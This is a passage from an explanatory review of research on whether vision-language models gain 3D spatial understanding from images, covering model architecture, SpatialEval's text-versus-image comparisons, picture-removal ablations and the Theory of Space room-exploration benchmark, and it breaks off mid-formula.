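# Do vision-language models learn 3D space from images, and do images help when the text is rich?

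## How vision-language models take in images, and how the two questions are tested

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. Developers build most VLMs by attaching an image-processing network to an existing language model. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read scanned documents, answer questions about rooms and streets, and guide robots. Much of this work requires spatial judgments, such as which of two objects is nearer, which way a chair faces, or what stands behind a wall. Since 2024, researchers have given VLMs the same spatial problems as pictures and as written descriptions. The models have often done better with the descriptions, and adding the pictures to the descriptions has helped little or made their answers worse. Other researchers have studied what models learn from training on images, in particular whether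 they gain knowledge of three-dimensional space that carries over to new scenes, new tasks and even plain text.

### From pixels to an answer

The standard design has three parts: a vision encoder, a language model and a connector between them. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) built about as simple a version as possible. They connected a vision encoder of about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model of 743 billion parameters, and trained only the 50-million-parameter connector. Their system and most others process a question about a picture in the same few steps.

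Software first cuts the image into small square patches. LLaVA-1.5, a widely copied open VLM, divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels wide (*Efficient Universal Perception Encoder*, 2026). The vision encoder then turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a vector, that reflects the patch and its surroundings. The encoder has usually already been trained separately. For Qwen2.5-VL, *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes a "CLIP-style" first stage, meaning training that pulls the vector for a picture towards the vector for its caption and away from those for other captions.

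Next, a small network called the projector maps each patch vector into the vector space of the language backbone, the text-trained model on which the VLM rests. Words are vectors there too, so the projected patches can stand in one sequence with the words of the question. In the notation of Lee and colleagues, slightly simplified:

p(answer | image, question) = f([P(E(image)); emb(question)])

Here E is the encoder, P is the projector, emb is the backbone's table of word vectors, f is the backbone, and the semicolon joins two sequences end to end. The backbone processes the whole sequence and produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

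The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a merger that compresses each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one, which would turn 576 vectors into 144. This compression can lose fine differences of position. Qwen3-VL's position code for images and video has coordinates for time, height and width but not depth, so the model has to estimate distance from the camera using cues in the picture, such as relative size, overlap and perspective.

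Training normally runs in stages. LLaVA-1.5's first stage trains only the projector, on 558,000 image-text pairs, and its second trains the projector and backbone together on 665,000 examples of instructions with answers. Researchers call the second stage visual instruction tuning. Qwen3-VL follows the same order on a far larger scale. Its merger trains alone on 67 billion tokens, then all three parts train together on about 2.1 trillion. The model then trains on instruction examples, learns to imitate a stronger model using only text, and goes through reinforcement learning.

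*Seeing Beyond Words* (2025) describes the LLaVA recipe, in which the model learns by predicting text given an image. This objective rewards an accurate 3D layout only where it helps predict the text, and the model can predict a caption like "a kitchen with a wooden table" without one. The Qwen team's training data does include text that depends on layout, such as descriptions of how objects relate to each other. It also includes single photographs paired with 3D boxes that give an object's position, size and orientation.

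Some recent models are built differently. In native multimodal pre-training, as *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines it, one model learns from scratch on mixed images and text, though it is still scored only on the text. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) lists Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as models whose base training includes images. Some designs also drop the encoder. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), an encoder-free model averaged 39.0% on visual questions, against 44.4% for a model with an encoder trained from scratch. The encoder-free model was furthest behind on reading documents (18.0% against 35.6%) and did no worse on a set of 3D questions (52.8% against 49.6%).

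### What "images add little" can mean

The phrase covers three claims. The image may be redundant because the text contains everything needed to answer. The model may ignore the image and give the same answer whatever the picture shows. Or the model may extract less from an image than from equivalent text, and score worse on the picture alone than on the description alone. Redundancy depends only on the problem, so it holds for every model and every person, while the other two depend on the particular model.

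Information theory gives redundancy an exact form. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. What an image adds about the answer, once the text is known, is the conditional mutual information:

I(answer; image | text) = H(answer | text) − H(answer | text, image)

A two-by-two grid holds a cat, a dog, a rabbit and an elephant, one per cell, with all arrangements equally likely. If the question is which animal is in the top-left cell and there is no text, there are four equally likely answers, or 2 bits of uncertainty, and a picture of the grid removes both. If the text lists every cell, with the rabbit and cat in the top row, in that order, and the dog and elephant below, no uncertainty remains, and the picture adds 0 − 0 = 0 bits, however sharp or detailed it is. If the text gives only the rows, so that the rabbit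 and cat are in the top row but in an unknown order, two answers remain, and the picture adds 1 − 0 = 1 bit by settling which is correct. The amount the picture adds depends on both the text and the question. If the question were which row the rabbit is in, the same partial text would leave no uncertainty, and the picture would add 0 bits.

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) note in *How Vision Becomes Language* that this quantity is the sum of two components: information that only the image carries, and synergy, which is information that neither the image nor the text gives alone. If an image shows which animal is in each cell of a grid and the text names a cell at random, neither alone helps to predict the animal in the named cell, but together they determine it. Many ordinary visual questions depend partly on synergy.

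All of this assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with an intercepted message that carries full information about the enemy's plans but is useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. They replace entropy with the lowest average surprise that any predictor in some limited family can reach, and define usable information as the drop in that surprise when the predictor receives the input. This definition formalizes the claim about poor extraction, because pixels and a written list of cells can carry the same information in the classical sense while a given family of models can use far more of it from the list.

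Usable information in this sense is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require that the family always contain a predictor that ignores the input, a condition they call "optional ignorance". A trained VLM, though, is one fixed predictor, and it may not ignore a useless picture. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the measure can fall below zero for single cases, which means that the model does better without the input. So a picture can raise or lower accuracy even when it adds 0 bits. Accuracy can fall if hundreds of image vectors disrupt a computation that the model would have completed from the text alone, or rise if the picture directly shows a layout that the text gives as dozens of pairwise relations the model must chain together. *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2024) reports such falls on SpatialEval, a benchmark of maps, mazes and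 grids in both text and image form, where removing a redundant picture raised several models' accuracy.

Measurements in bits cannot show whether a model ignores an image. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the colour of a sidewalk. The photograph holds the answer, but the question and its options favour "gray" so strongly that a model can answer without looking at it. A direct check is to change the picture and see whether the answer changes. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses images that violate common sense, so that a guess from habit tends to be wrong. When the text is sufficient, ignoring the picture is not a fault, because an ideal reader could do the same.

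Researchers have also tried to measure the use of images from inside the model, but their estimates need careful interpretation. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) estimated synergy for 26 VLMs with respect to each model's own prediction, whether or not it was correct. On two of their four benchmarks, models with more synergy lost clearly more accuracy when the researchers removed the image (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.74). The link was weaker on the other two. During LLaVA-1.5's training, they found that synergy stayed negligible while only the projector was learning and rose during visual instruction tuning. By contrast, Wu and colleagues estimated synergy at below 2% at the last layer of two LLaVA models, with about 82% of the information unique to language.

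The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Xiu and colleagues used the input vectors as their two sources, while Wu and colleagues used the vectors at each layer. Wu and colleagues report that by the last layer the backbone has moved picture content into the positions of the question's words, where it counts as language. A small visual share late in the network is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored the picture.

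### What 3D understanding has to support

A model that knows 3D space must be able to judge depth and which way an object faces, predict how a scene would look from another position, and combine several partial views into one layout. Telling which of two objects is further left in a photograph doesn't require this knowledge, because the flat picture is enough.

Even simple words like "left" are difficult because their meaning can depend on orientation. In *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, Liu, Emerson and Collier (2022) collected more than 10,000 pairs of a photograph and a caption that is either true or false. In one photograph, a potted plant is to the left of a bench from the camera's position but to the right of it by the bench's own front and back. Egocentric descriptions use the viewer's position ("the plant is ahead of me, to the left"), allocentric descriptions use a fixed map independent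 of the viewer ("the plant is north of the bench"), and object-centred descriptions use the object's own left and right. Converting one kind of description into another requires knowing the viewer's position and heading, or the object's orientation, so it tests more than vocabulary. People scored 95.4% on a sample of the captions. The best of the four VLMs tested scored around 70%, and the models did especially badly on orientation, but they were small early models, so the figure doesn't show how well current ones perform.

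A model that does well with single views can still fail to combine several. With images, the system that Lee and colleagues built scored 24.4 points higher on spatial relations and 20.2 points higher on relative depth than it did without them. On eight tasks with several images per question, the gain was 1.8 points. The researchers had trained the projector on single images only. Some of that weakness came from unusable responses, since the scoring program could not find an answer in 44.5% of the responses to those tasks.

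A correct answer on familiar material can come from a memorised regularity. Better evidence is transfer, meaning improvement on scenes, tasks or input types that the training did not contain. Four tests make increasing demands:

1. New scenes. The questions keep their form, and the rooms or objects are new. Liu and colleagues made one such split by dividing up the object names, so that a model trained on captions about dogs met none in the test.
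2. New question types. Training on which object is nearer should help with, say, what someone at the far end of the room would have on their left, if both draw on one layout.
3. A new input type, such as pure text. No picture enters, so the vision encoder cannot contribute, and any gain must lie in the backbone. Training only a projector can never pass this test, because the backbone stays as it was.
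4. Action. The model has to choose movements and keep its layout up to date as the view changes, and an early mistake spoils later steps.

The order is rough, and a model might pass the text test and still fail in an unfamiliar building. But training can improve results much more on the easiest test than on the next one. Lee and colleagues trained the projector for GLM-5.2 on 1,000 jigsaw examples. Accuracy on held-out examples built the same way rose from 42.4% to 81.6%. On the jigsaw task of BLINK, a separate benchmark of visual perception, it rose from 50.7% to 56.7%, and on BLINK's other 13 tasks it went from 39.5% to 39.3%. Gains from training on other skills carried over more. For example, training on visual similarity added 26.7 points on the matching BLINK task and 5.9 on the rest. Each result comes from a single training run.

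### The experimental designs

SpatialEval, by Wang and colleagues, gives a model the same problem as text only, image only, and image plus text. The question itself is always in words, even in the image-only condition. Because the content of the problem stays the same, differences in accuracy reflect the form of the input. The modality gap is text-only accuracy minus image-only accuracy, and it bears on how well the model extracts spatial information from images. Comparing image-plus-text accuracy with text-only accuracy shows the effect of adding a redundant picture. The design favors text over images, because the written description already names the objects and states their relations, which the model has to work out for itself in the image-only condition.

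In a blind test, a model answers questions about an image without seeing it. This controls for what the model can guess from the wording, the answer options and general knowledge. GLM-5.2 scored 42.3% blind on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions with pictures, and 56.8% with the pictures; chance is 12.2%. On questions about motion illusions, *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) reports 87.95% for a text-only model, presumably because a question about movement in a still picture suggests that the movement is an illusion. Regularities of this sort are called non-visual shortcuts. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that blind accuracy was higher than the accuracy gained by adding images, for every pairing of model and benchmark it covered. The Qwen team uses a blind test to filter part of its training data, discarding mathematics problems that a model can solve without the picture. However, a high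 blind score does not prove that a model ignores the image when it has one, since the model may be able to reach the same answer with or without using it.

A matched backbone comparison tests a VLM and the text-only model it was built from on the same questions, which controls for the language ability the VLM inherited. It does not isolate the effect of images, because the VLM's further training can include text as well. Qwen3-VL, for example, trained on a great deal of text after it split from its backbone, and that text could account for a gain on text-only spatial questions. Natively multimodal models may have no text-only backbone to compare with. *ASTERISM* (2026) lists early-fusion multimodal pre-training among the features of Qwen3.5-9B, so that model does not allow a clean comparison of this kind.

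Training two copies of a model, one with images and one without, controls for the effect of extra training. This method comes closest to isolating what the images contribute, but it takes the most resources. Tong, Fan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained models from scratch on text and visual data and found that the two complemented each other. The experimenter still has to decide what to give the copy without images in their place. If it gets nothing, it has less training. If it gets written descriptions of the same scenes, the experiment compares pictures with descriptions. If it gets unrelated text, the copy with images has more material about space.

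## SpatialEval: the same maps, mazes and grids as text and as pictures

SpatialEval made the comparison of text, image and both prominent. Wang and colleagues, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Salesforce and Microsoft Research, presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. Two benchmarks from earlier that year had raised a similar doubt about diagrams. In MathVerse, Renrui Zhang and colleagues argued that VLMs solve mathematics problems mainly from the wording rather than the figure. In IsoBench, Deqing Fu and colleagues gave models the same problem in several equivalent forms. Wang and colleagues applied the idea to spatial problems. The models they tested mostly did worse from a picture than from a description, and several did better once the researchers removed the picture. The first result has exceptions in the paper's data, and the second is much clearer on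 one task than on the others.

### The four tasks

The picture version of Spatial-Map shows a handful of invented places, such as Unicorn Umbrellas and Gale Gifts, on a white page. The text version gives the compass directions between pairs of places. The questions ask for the direction from one place to another, and which or how many places lie in a given direction.

Maze-Nav shows a small maze of coloured blocks, with black walls, white passages, a green start and a red exit. A blue line already marks the route, so the model only has to follow it. In the text version, the same maze is made of keyboard characters, with # for a wall and X for the route. The model must answer how many right turns the route has, how many turns it has in total, and whether the exit is directly below the start.

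Spatial-Grid is a five-by-five grid with one of five animals in each cell. The written version lists the animals row by row. The model has to count one kind of animal or name the animal in a given cell.

A program generates the material for these three tasks, so a model is unlikely to have been trained on the same items. *Eureka* (2024), a Microsoft Research report that reused the tasks, reports 1,500 items per task in each input condition.

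The fourth task, Spatial-Real, uses photographs from the Densely Captioned Images collection, whose captions average more than 1,000 words. Wang and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about counts, positions and relations, such as how many cranes are lifting an orange truck bed. The caption for that photograph mentions the cranes suspending the truck bed and describes one as being to the right of another, so a reader can work out the number without the photograph.

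The three generated tasks are two-dimensional. None requires judging depth, changing viewpoint or guessing what an object hides, so a model could get full marks without any knowledge of 3D space. The photographs show 3D scenes, but many questions about counts and positions, such as the one about the cranes, can be answered from the flat picture alone.

### One question in three forms

One of the maps has six places, and its description relates them in nine statements:

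- Brews Brothers Pub is southeast of Whale's Watches.
- Himalayan Hot Springs is southeast of both of those.
- Dragonfly Drones is southwest of Himalayan Hot Springs and southeast of Brews Brothers Pub.
- Unicorn Umbrellas is southwest of Brews Brothers Pub and northwest of Dragonfly Drones.
- Gale Gifts is northeast of Unicorn Umbrellas and southwest of Himalayan Hot Springs.

The question is in which direction Whale's Watches lies from Dragonfly Drones, and the options are the four diagonal directions.

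In the text-only condition, no statement directly links Whale's Watches and Dragonfly Drones, so the model has to use a third place to work out their relation. Dragonfly Drones is southeast of Brews Brothers Pub, which is southeast of Whale's Watches, so Whale's Watches is northwest of Dragonfly Drones.

In the image-only condition, the model gets the picture, a sentence explaining that it is a map with named objects, and the same question. It has to find two labels and compare their positions, without following a chain of relations. In the image-plus-text condition, it gets the picture and the nine statements, which are introduced in the prompt as a description of the same figure.

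The statements are enough to answer this question and the other two about this map, so the text is sufficient for the experiment. Three places lie southwest of Himalayan Hot Springs, but counting them requires checking all five other places. The statements don't determine the whole map, however. For example, only the picture would show whether Gale Gifts is east or west of Brews Brothers Pub.

Wang and colleagues asked every model to answer concisely first and then explain its reasoning step by step. Reasoning written after the answer cannot improve it, so if the models followed the instruction, the scores measure how well they answer with almost no written reasoning beforehand.

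Wang and colleagues chose this prompt because it did better than a bare "Answer:" in their early trials. With the longer prompt, Vicuna-13B, a text-only model, went from 25% to 46% on the text, and the VLM built on it went from 25% to 40% on the images. The gap between text and images therefore grew from zero to six points.

### Accuracy from text, image and both

The researchers tested a range of open models and several proprietary ones, all released by mid-2024. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the four proprietary VLMs, in the order text-only / image-only / image-plus-text.

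| Model | Spatial-Map | Maze-Nav | Spatial-Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 61.9 / 34.8 / 60.6 | 27.7 / 16.3 / 33.2 | 95.7 / 45.5 / 88.8 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 45.3 / 26.3 / 45.6 | 22.3 / 21.9 / 20.3 | 62.0 / 51.2 / 68.7 |
| GPT-4V | 55.5 / 23.7 / 49.0 | 32.1 / 26.3 / 33.3 | 92.3 / 66.8 / 92.4 |
| GPT-4o | 61.6 / 61.7 / 64.3 | 35.3 / 41.0 / 38.2 | 98.6 / 83.3 / 98.9 |

Guessing gives 25% on the map and the grid. On the maze it gives about 33%, because the third question has only two options.

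GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model with image input, answered 66.8% of the grid questions correctly from the picture alone, 92.3% from the text alone, and 92.4% from both, so adding the picture to the text made almost no difference. Across all twelve comparisons in the table, adding the picture changed accuracy by between −6.9 and +6.7 points, with a mean gain of about a quarter of a point.

The gap between text-only and image-only accuracy varied a lot between tasks. Averaged over the four models, text-only accuracy was higher by 25.5 points on the grid, 19.5 on the map and 3.0 on the maze. One plausible reason is that the three kinds of text leave the model different amounts to work out. The grid text names every animal in its place, so the model has nothing to recognise. The maze text is a picture made of characters, so the model still has to work out which character lies below which.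 But most maze scores were no better than guessing, which could also explain the small gap there.

Wang and colleagues write that both proprietary and open models were consistently less accurate with the image alone than with the text alone or with both. GPT-4o is an exception on two of the three tasks. On the map it scored 61.7% from the image and 61.6% from the text, a difference of one or two questions in 1,500. On the maze it did better from the image (41.0% against 35.3%), and adding the text to the image lowered its score to 38.2%. With 1,500 questions per condition, chance would typically shift the difference between image and text by about 1.8 points, so the 5.7-point gap is probably not just luck, although the researchers ran the proprietary models only once. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the four models from images on every task, which suggests that the gap between images and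 text on maps and mazes was partly due to weaknesses in particular models.

The open models add less evidence than their number suggests, because many of them were close to guessing. The eight open VLMs for which Wang and colleagues give detailed scores got 16–29% on the map, 23–39% on the maze and 23–47% on the grid from the image alone. Their text-only backbones got 29–39%, 23–36% and 41–62%. The two conditions differ clearly only on the grid. For example, Mistral-7B scored 62.1% from the grid text, while LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, the VLM built on it, scored 47.1% from the picture.

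Some scores are well below chance. Vicuna-7B answered 7% of the counting questions about the map correctly from the text, while random guessing would give 25%. A model can only score that low if it systematically prefers wrong options or gives answers that the scoring program doesn't accept. Ecosyste.ms' *SpatialEval* page, a copy of the documentation for the benchmark's code, lists exact match as the scoring rule, which could mark a correct answer wrong because of how it is written.

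On photographs the difference was larger. Text-only language models that read the captions scored 71.6–88.4%, with Llama-3-8B highest. Six VLMs that saw only the photographs scored 32.9–44.5%. When the VLMs got the caption as well, their average rose from 40% to 70%. Three of them have a backbone in the comparison:

| Backbone | Backbone, caption only | LLaVA-1.6, photo only | LLaVA-1.6, photo and caption |
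|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 71.6 | 43.2 | 80.6 |
| Vicuna-13B | 84.5 | 44.5 | 83.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.0 | 36.8 | 76.1 |

Spatial-Real probably had only 155 questions, since all sixteen published accuracies match whole numbers of correct answers out of 155. Even in a test that small, forty-point gaps are far too large to be due to chance. LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, given both photo and caption, beat its backbone by nine points, but that is only about 14 questions and could be due to chance.

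The forty points are harder to interpret. A caption of more than 1,000 words records someone's careful inspection of the photograph, so the design favors text especially strongly here. The comparison shows that these VLMs extracted much less from a photograph than a careful person had written down about it, but not that they would have learned little from the photograph if it had come with an ordinary caption of a sentence or two. The design also lacks a blind test, with neither photo nor caption, so we don't know how much of each score comes from sensible guesses about cranes and trucks.

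### Taking the picture away, or changing it

The most striking results come from a second set of experiments. Wang and colleagues kept the text description and did one of three things to the picture. They removed it, they put random visual noise in its place, or they replaced it with another picture from the same task, which showed a different layout and so contradicted the text. Five open VLMs went through all the versions. Their accuracy on Spatial-Grid, in per cent, was:

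| Model | Matching picture | No picture | Noise | Mismatched picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 39.0 | 59.1 | 34.8 | 36.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 58.8 | 73.1 | 61.5 | 41.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B | 47.8 | 58.1 | 51.1 | 36.3 |
| Bunny-Phi-2-EVA | 40.1 | 48.3 | 43.7 | 30.1 |
| Qwen-VL | 34.9 | 42.5 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

All five models did best with no picture. LLaVA-1.6-34B gained 20.1 points without the picture, the largest effect in the experiment. A sixth model, LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, lost 4.6 points without it.

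These results are good evidence that a correct but redundant picture can do harm, but much weaker evidence that the models ignored the picture. Three of the five models lost between 10 and 17 points when the picture showed a different grid from the text, so they were clearly taking something from it. Either they sometimes followed the picture or the conflict confused them. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the mismatched pictures that VLMs don't rely heavily on visual information when the text is adequate.

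LLaVA-1.6-34B's accuracy was between 34.8% and 39.0% whatever the picture contained, and 59.1% with no picture, so the presence of a picture mattered far more than its content. Perhaps its training, in which pictures usually contained the answer, had taught it to give less weight to long descriptions when a picture was present. Or the extra vectors may have disrupted how it read the rows. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, and the other models may have had a different problem.

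On the maze task, five of six models improved when the picture was removed, by up to 7.5 points, and LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B gained 6.5 points when noise replaced it. Mismatched pictures raised accuracy slightly for six of seven models, but five of those six gained no more than one point, which is within the range of chance.

The maze gains may not reflect better reading of the maze. On the yes/no question about the exit, nearly all the detailed scores for open models fall into two groups, one at 33–36% and the other at 58–68%. A model that gave the same answer for every maze would score in one of these groups if one answer were right for a third of the mazes and the other for two thirds. Switching from mostly "yes" to mostly "no" would then change a model's average on the task by about 11 points, even if it understood the mazes no differently. The published averages for the replacement tests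 don't separate the three questions, so gains of 6 or 7 points could come from such a switch. The grid results are more trustworthy because the questions had four options and models scored well above chance.

Wang and colleagues also compared VLMs with their backbones on text alone. This comparison helps show what image training does for the language model, so it belongs with other experiments on that question.

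### Newer models on the same tasks

Microsoft Research reran the three generated tasks a few months later for *Eureka*, using newer models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and repeating each run three times. Image-only accuracy was again generally the lowest, and neither text-only nor image-plus-text was consistently best. The one large exception was Gemini 1.5 Pro on the maze, where it did far better from the picture alone than from the text or from both together. The picture was also the better maze input for GPT-4o. Even so, the best maze result was only about 15 points above guessing.

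Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, greatly changed the text-only scores. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, gave nine models the map and maze questions as text. On the maze, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini reached about 80%, and the other seven scored between 40% and 50%. On the map, o1 scored 83.8% and o3-mini about 4 points lower, with a smaller spread among the rest. Two of SpatialEval's authors, Vibhav Vineet and Neel Joshi, took part in this study, so it is not a fully independent check, but the tasks and scoring leave little room for judgment.

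These results suggest that the poor maze scores of 2024 had much to do with models not reasoning step by step before answering. Counting turns along a route of X's is tedious but not difficult for a system that can go through it one step at a time. But reasoning first is not enough by itself, since DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking all do so and still did worse on the maze than Llama 3.1 405B, which doesn't. Many models could also find the right answer, but not reliably. When Balachandran and colleagues sampled five answers per question and took the best one, most models' maze accuracy rose by 15 to 25 points.

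Balachandran and colleagues tested only the text-only condition, so their study doesn't show what happened to the modality gap. If reasoning helps as much with pictures, both scores could rise and the gap could stay the same. If models struggle mainly with reading the picture, reasoning would raise the text score more and widen the gap. A model that can accurately describe the picture in its reasoning might close the gap.

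Other reports cover image input. *Mind the Gap* (2025) includes Maze-Nav among its tests of orientation and still describes its questions as challenging for VLMs. For photographs, Wizwand's leaderboard *Spatial Reasoning (Single-Image) on SpatialEval Real*, updated in February 2026, lists open VLMs of 7 to 8 billion parameters at 54.1% to 68.9%. The listing doesn't show whether the models also had the captions. If they saw only the photographs, small models have improved by about 20 points since 2024, but the best would still be below the weakest text-only model that read the captions in the original study. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 58.5% in its ordinary mode and 54.1% in thinking mode. On a test of roughly 155 questions, the difference is about seven answers, which is too few to conclude that thinking lowers accuracy.

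*From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tested proprietary models on computer-generated pixel-art mazes and concluded that high maze accuracy does not imply visual planning. BFS stands for breadth-first search, which explores a maze one step at a time in all directions. A model could solve a maze correctly by copying the picture into a grid of characters and searching that grid, in which case it would do most of the spatial work in text.

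The original pattern held for most models of late 2024, with exceptions on mazes. Text-only scores have since risen sharply. Testing a reasoning model under all three input conditions would show whether the pattern still holds, but none of the later results include such a test.

### Translation into language

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to how VLMs are built. They say current models "translate" the picture into the space of language and then do all their reasoning there. The written description is already in language and contains no errors of perception, so a model that relies on its own translation should do worse than one given the correct text. They argue that future models should treat vision as a source of information in its own right and reason over vision and language together.

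The account fits the grid well. Suppose a model recognises each animal correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent. It would then read all 25 cells correctly in about 60% of grids (0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60). Not every error changes the answer to a question, but one misread cell can make a count wrong, a risk that the written grid removes.

The explanation that models receive the picture as an inferior copy of the text fits the map task less well, because GPT-4o was no less accurate with the image alone than with the text alone. The likely reason is that a description can be correct and complete but still hard to use, like the statements about Whale's Watches, which a model has to chain together.

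Poor translation also doesn't explain why adding a picture would lower a model's score when it already has good text, because the model could use the text instead of the badly translated picture. LLaVA-1.6-34B scored 24.3 points lower with a noise image than with no image. Noise contains no layout to translate badly, so something else must have caused that loss.

The researchers offer the explanation as an interpretation at the end of their paper, and none of their experiments tests it directly. They didn't compare architectures or check what the models could identify in a picture before testing their reasoning about it. When a model answers wrongly from an image, the vision encoder may have failed to encode a cell's position, the projector may have lost the position on the way to the backbone, or the backbone may have received it in a form it hadn't learned to use. All three faults would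 produce the same low score on SpatialEval, but each would need a different fix.

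## Theory of Space: exploring the same rooms through text and through images

In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models explore several rooms one view at a time and write down a map of the layout as they went. Comparing these maps with the true layout can show where a model goes wrong, which final scores like SpatialEval's can't. On later questions, the best models scored about 90% when given written reports of each view and about 60% when given pictures of the same rooms. People did better with the pictures.

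### Three rooms and twelve objects

A program generates each scene, which has three connected rooms. Each room is a grid of six by six cells and contains four household objects, each facing north, south, east or west. The researchers made 100 scenes and built each one as both a text world and a 3D interior in a simulator, with identical layouts.

The agent starts at a random position and knows the number of rooms and the names of all the objects. It can go to an object it can see, turn by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or observe the 90 degrees in front of it. It can also ask for a visible object's exact coordinates, but the models rarely did. The agent decides when to stop but can take at most 20 steps.

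In the text world, an observation lists each visible object with a rough direction, a rough distance and, where it can be determined, which way it faces. "Front-left" covers a range of 22.5 degrees, and "near" means up to two grid units away. In the image world, an observation is a first-person picture of 384 by 384 pixels. Higher resolution brought no improvement. Agents in the image world also get two reference pictures. One has coloured cylinders at known distances, and the other shows each object from the front and, if it has a distinct front, from the side.

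After exploring, the model answers nine kinds of open-ended question, three of each per scene, for a total of 2,700 questions in each condition. Some are about routes and viewpoints, and others are about the layout as a whole. If an answer has both a direction and a distance, each is worth half a mark.

An agent can fail because it explored badly or because it misunderstood what it observed. To separate the two, Theory of Space also gives models the observations from a scripted tour. The script for images, SCOUT, turns a full circle in every room and needs about nine steps. A text description like "front-left, near" leaves several positions possible, so the script for text, STRATEGIST, keeps choosing new viewpoints until only one position fits each object. An object that could be anywhere on the 20-by-20 map starts with log₂(400) ≈ 8.6 bits of uncertainty, and STRATEGIST's observations remove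 all of it.

### Models score higher in text, people in images

The table gives average scores in per cent.

| | Scripted, text | Scripted, images | Own exploration, text | Own exploration, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.4 | 57.1 | 72.0 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 60.5 | 81.5 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.6 | 43.1 | 65.9 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 45.6 | 24.9 | 36.8 | 21.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 23.4 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 14.4 |
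| People | – | – | 86.7 | 96.4 |

Every model did better in text. The difference in the scripted columns is slightly too large for GPT-5.2, because STRATEGIST collects more evidence than SCOUT. When the researchers used SCOUT in the text world too, GPT-5.2 scored 83.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 86.7%. With the same script in both worlds, the gap between text and images is about 27 points for GPT-5.2, down from 33, and stays at about 26 for Gemini.

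Poor exploration explains little of the remaining gap between text and images. GPT-5.2 scored about 12 points lower in text and 11 lower in images when it explored for itself than when it followed SCOUT. It tended to head for each new door on sight, before it had finished exploring the current room, while Gemini usually looked all round first and lost less. The gap also doesn't grow much with the size of the building. With scripted tours, GPT-5.2's text score was 33.0 points above its image score in two rooms, 33.3 in three and 33.9 in four, while Gemini's gap shrank slightly. If the image agents' main problem were combining many views, adding rooms should have lowered their scores more than the text agents' scores.

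The human scores come from three people who explored five text scenes and five image scenes. The fair comparison is with models that also explored for themselves. Gemini scored 5 points below people in text and 39 points below them in images. With so few people and scenes, the 10-point difference between people's text and image scores is uncertain, but the small sample is much less likely to explain Gemini's 39-point gap.

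In text, people did worst when giving coordinates for all the objects, scoring 66.6% against 93.4% from images. With instruments such as protractors and compasses, their average rose to 99.0% in both worlds. The descriptions therefore contained the information people needed, and their difficulty was evidently in working out the geometry in their heads. The pictures also contained enough information, since people answered nearly everything correctly from them. The models' low image scores are therefore very likely due to a failure to extract that information, rather than to its absence from the pictures.

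### The largest losses involve an object's own viewpoint

Gemini's scores are the best guide to which questions become harder, because using a different text script barely changed its average. These are its scores with scripted exploration, in per cent.

| What the model must work out | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance from one object to another | 82.7 | 63.8 |
| Where a target is for someone standing at an object and facing its way | 92.7 | 36.3 |
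| Which object's viewpoint matches a described view | 97.0 | 57.5 |
| Where a target is after a series of moves | 87.5 | 49.0 |
| Which moves lead to a given view | 75.7 | 58.0 |
| Coordinates of all the objects | 86.2 | 67.2 |
| Order in which objects pass in front during a full turn | 91.3 | 85.3 |
| Where a target is from given coordinates and heading | 85.7 | 70.4 |
| The agent's own coordinates, from a given view | 80.0 | 57.0 |

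Gemini scored only 6 points lower with images than with text on the full turn, which requires knowing only the bearing of each object from the starting point. It scored 56 points lower on taking an object's viewpoint, which requires knowing which way the object faces. GPT-5.2 had its smallest and largest losses on the same two tasks (15 and 53 points). The 36.3% may even overstate Gemini's ability, since a model that judged every distance correctly and every direction wrongly would get 50% on that task.

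Judging which way objects face cannot be the only problem, though. Gemini also lost 19 points when asked for the direction and distance between two objects, which don't depend on which way either object faces.

### The cognitive-map probe

To see how GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro represented the layout, Zhang and colleagues asked them for two written maps at each step as the models explored on their own. The first, the cognitive map, covers everything seen so far and has the starting point as its origin. The second covers only what is in view and is centred on the agent. An error in the second map points to a misread observation. If an object is correct in the second map but wrong in the cognitive map, the model has failed to combine or keep the information.

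The score for positions in the cognitive map is

(K/N) · e^(−RMSE/L)

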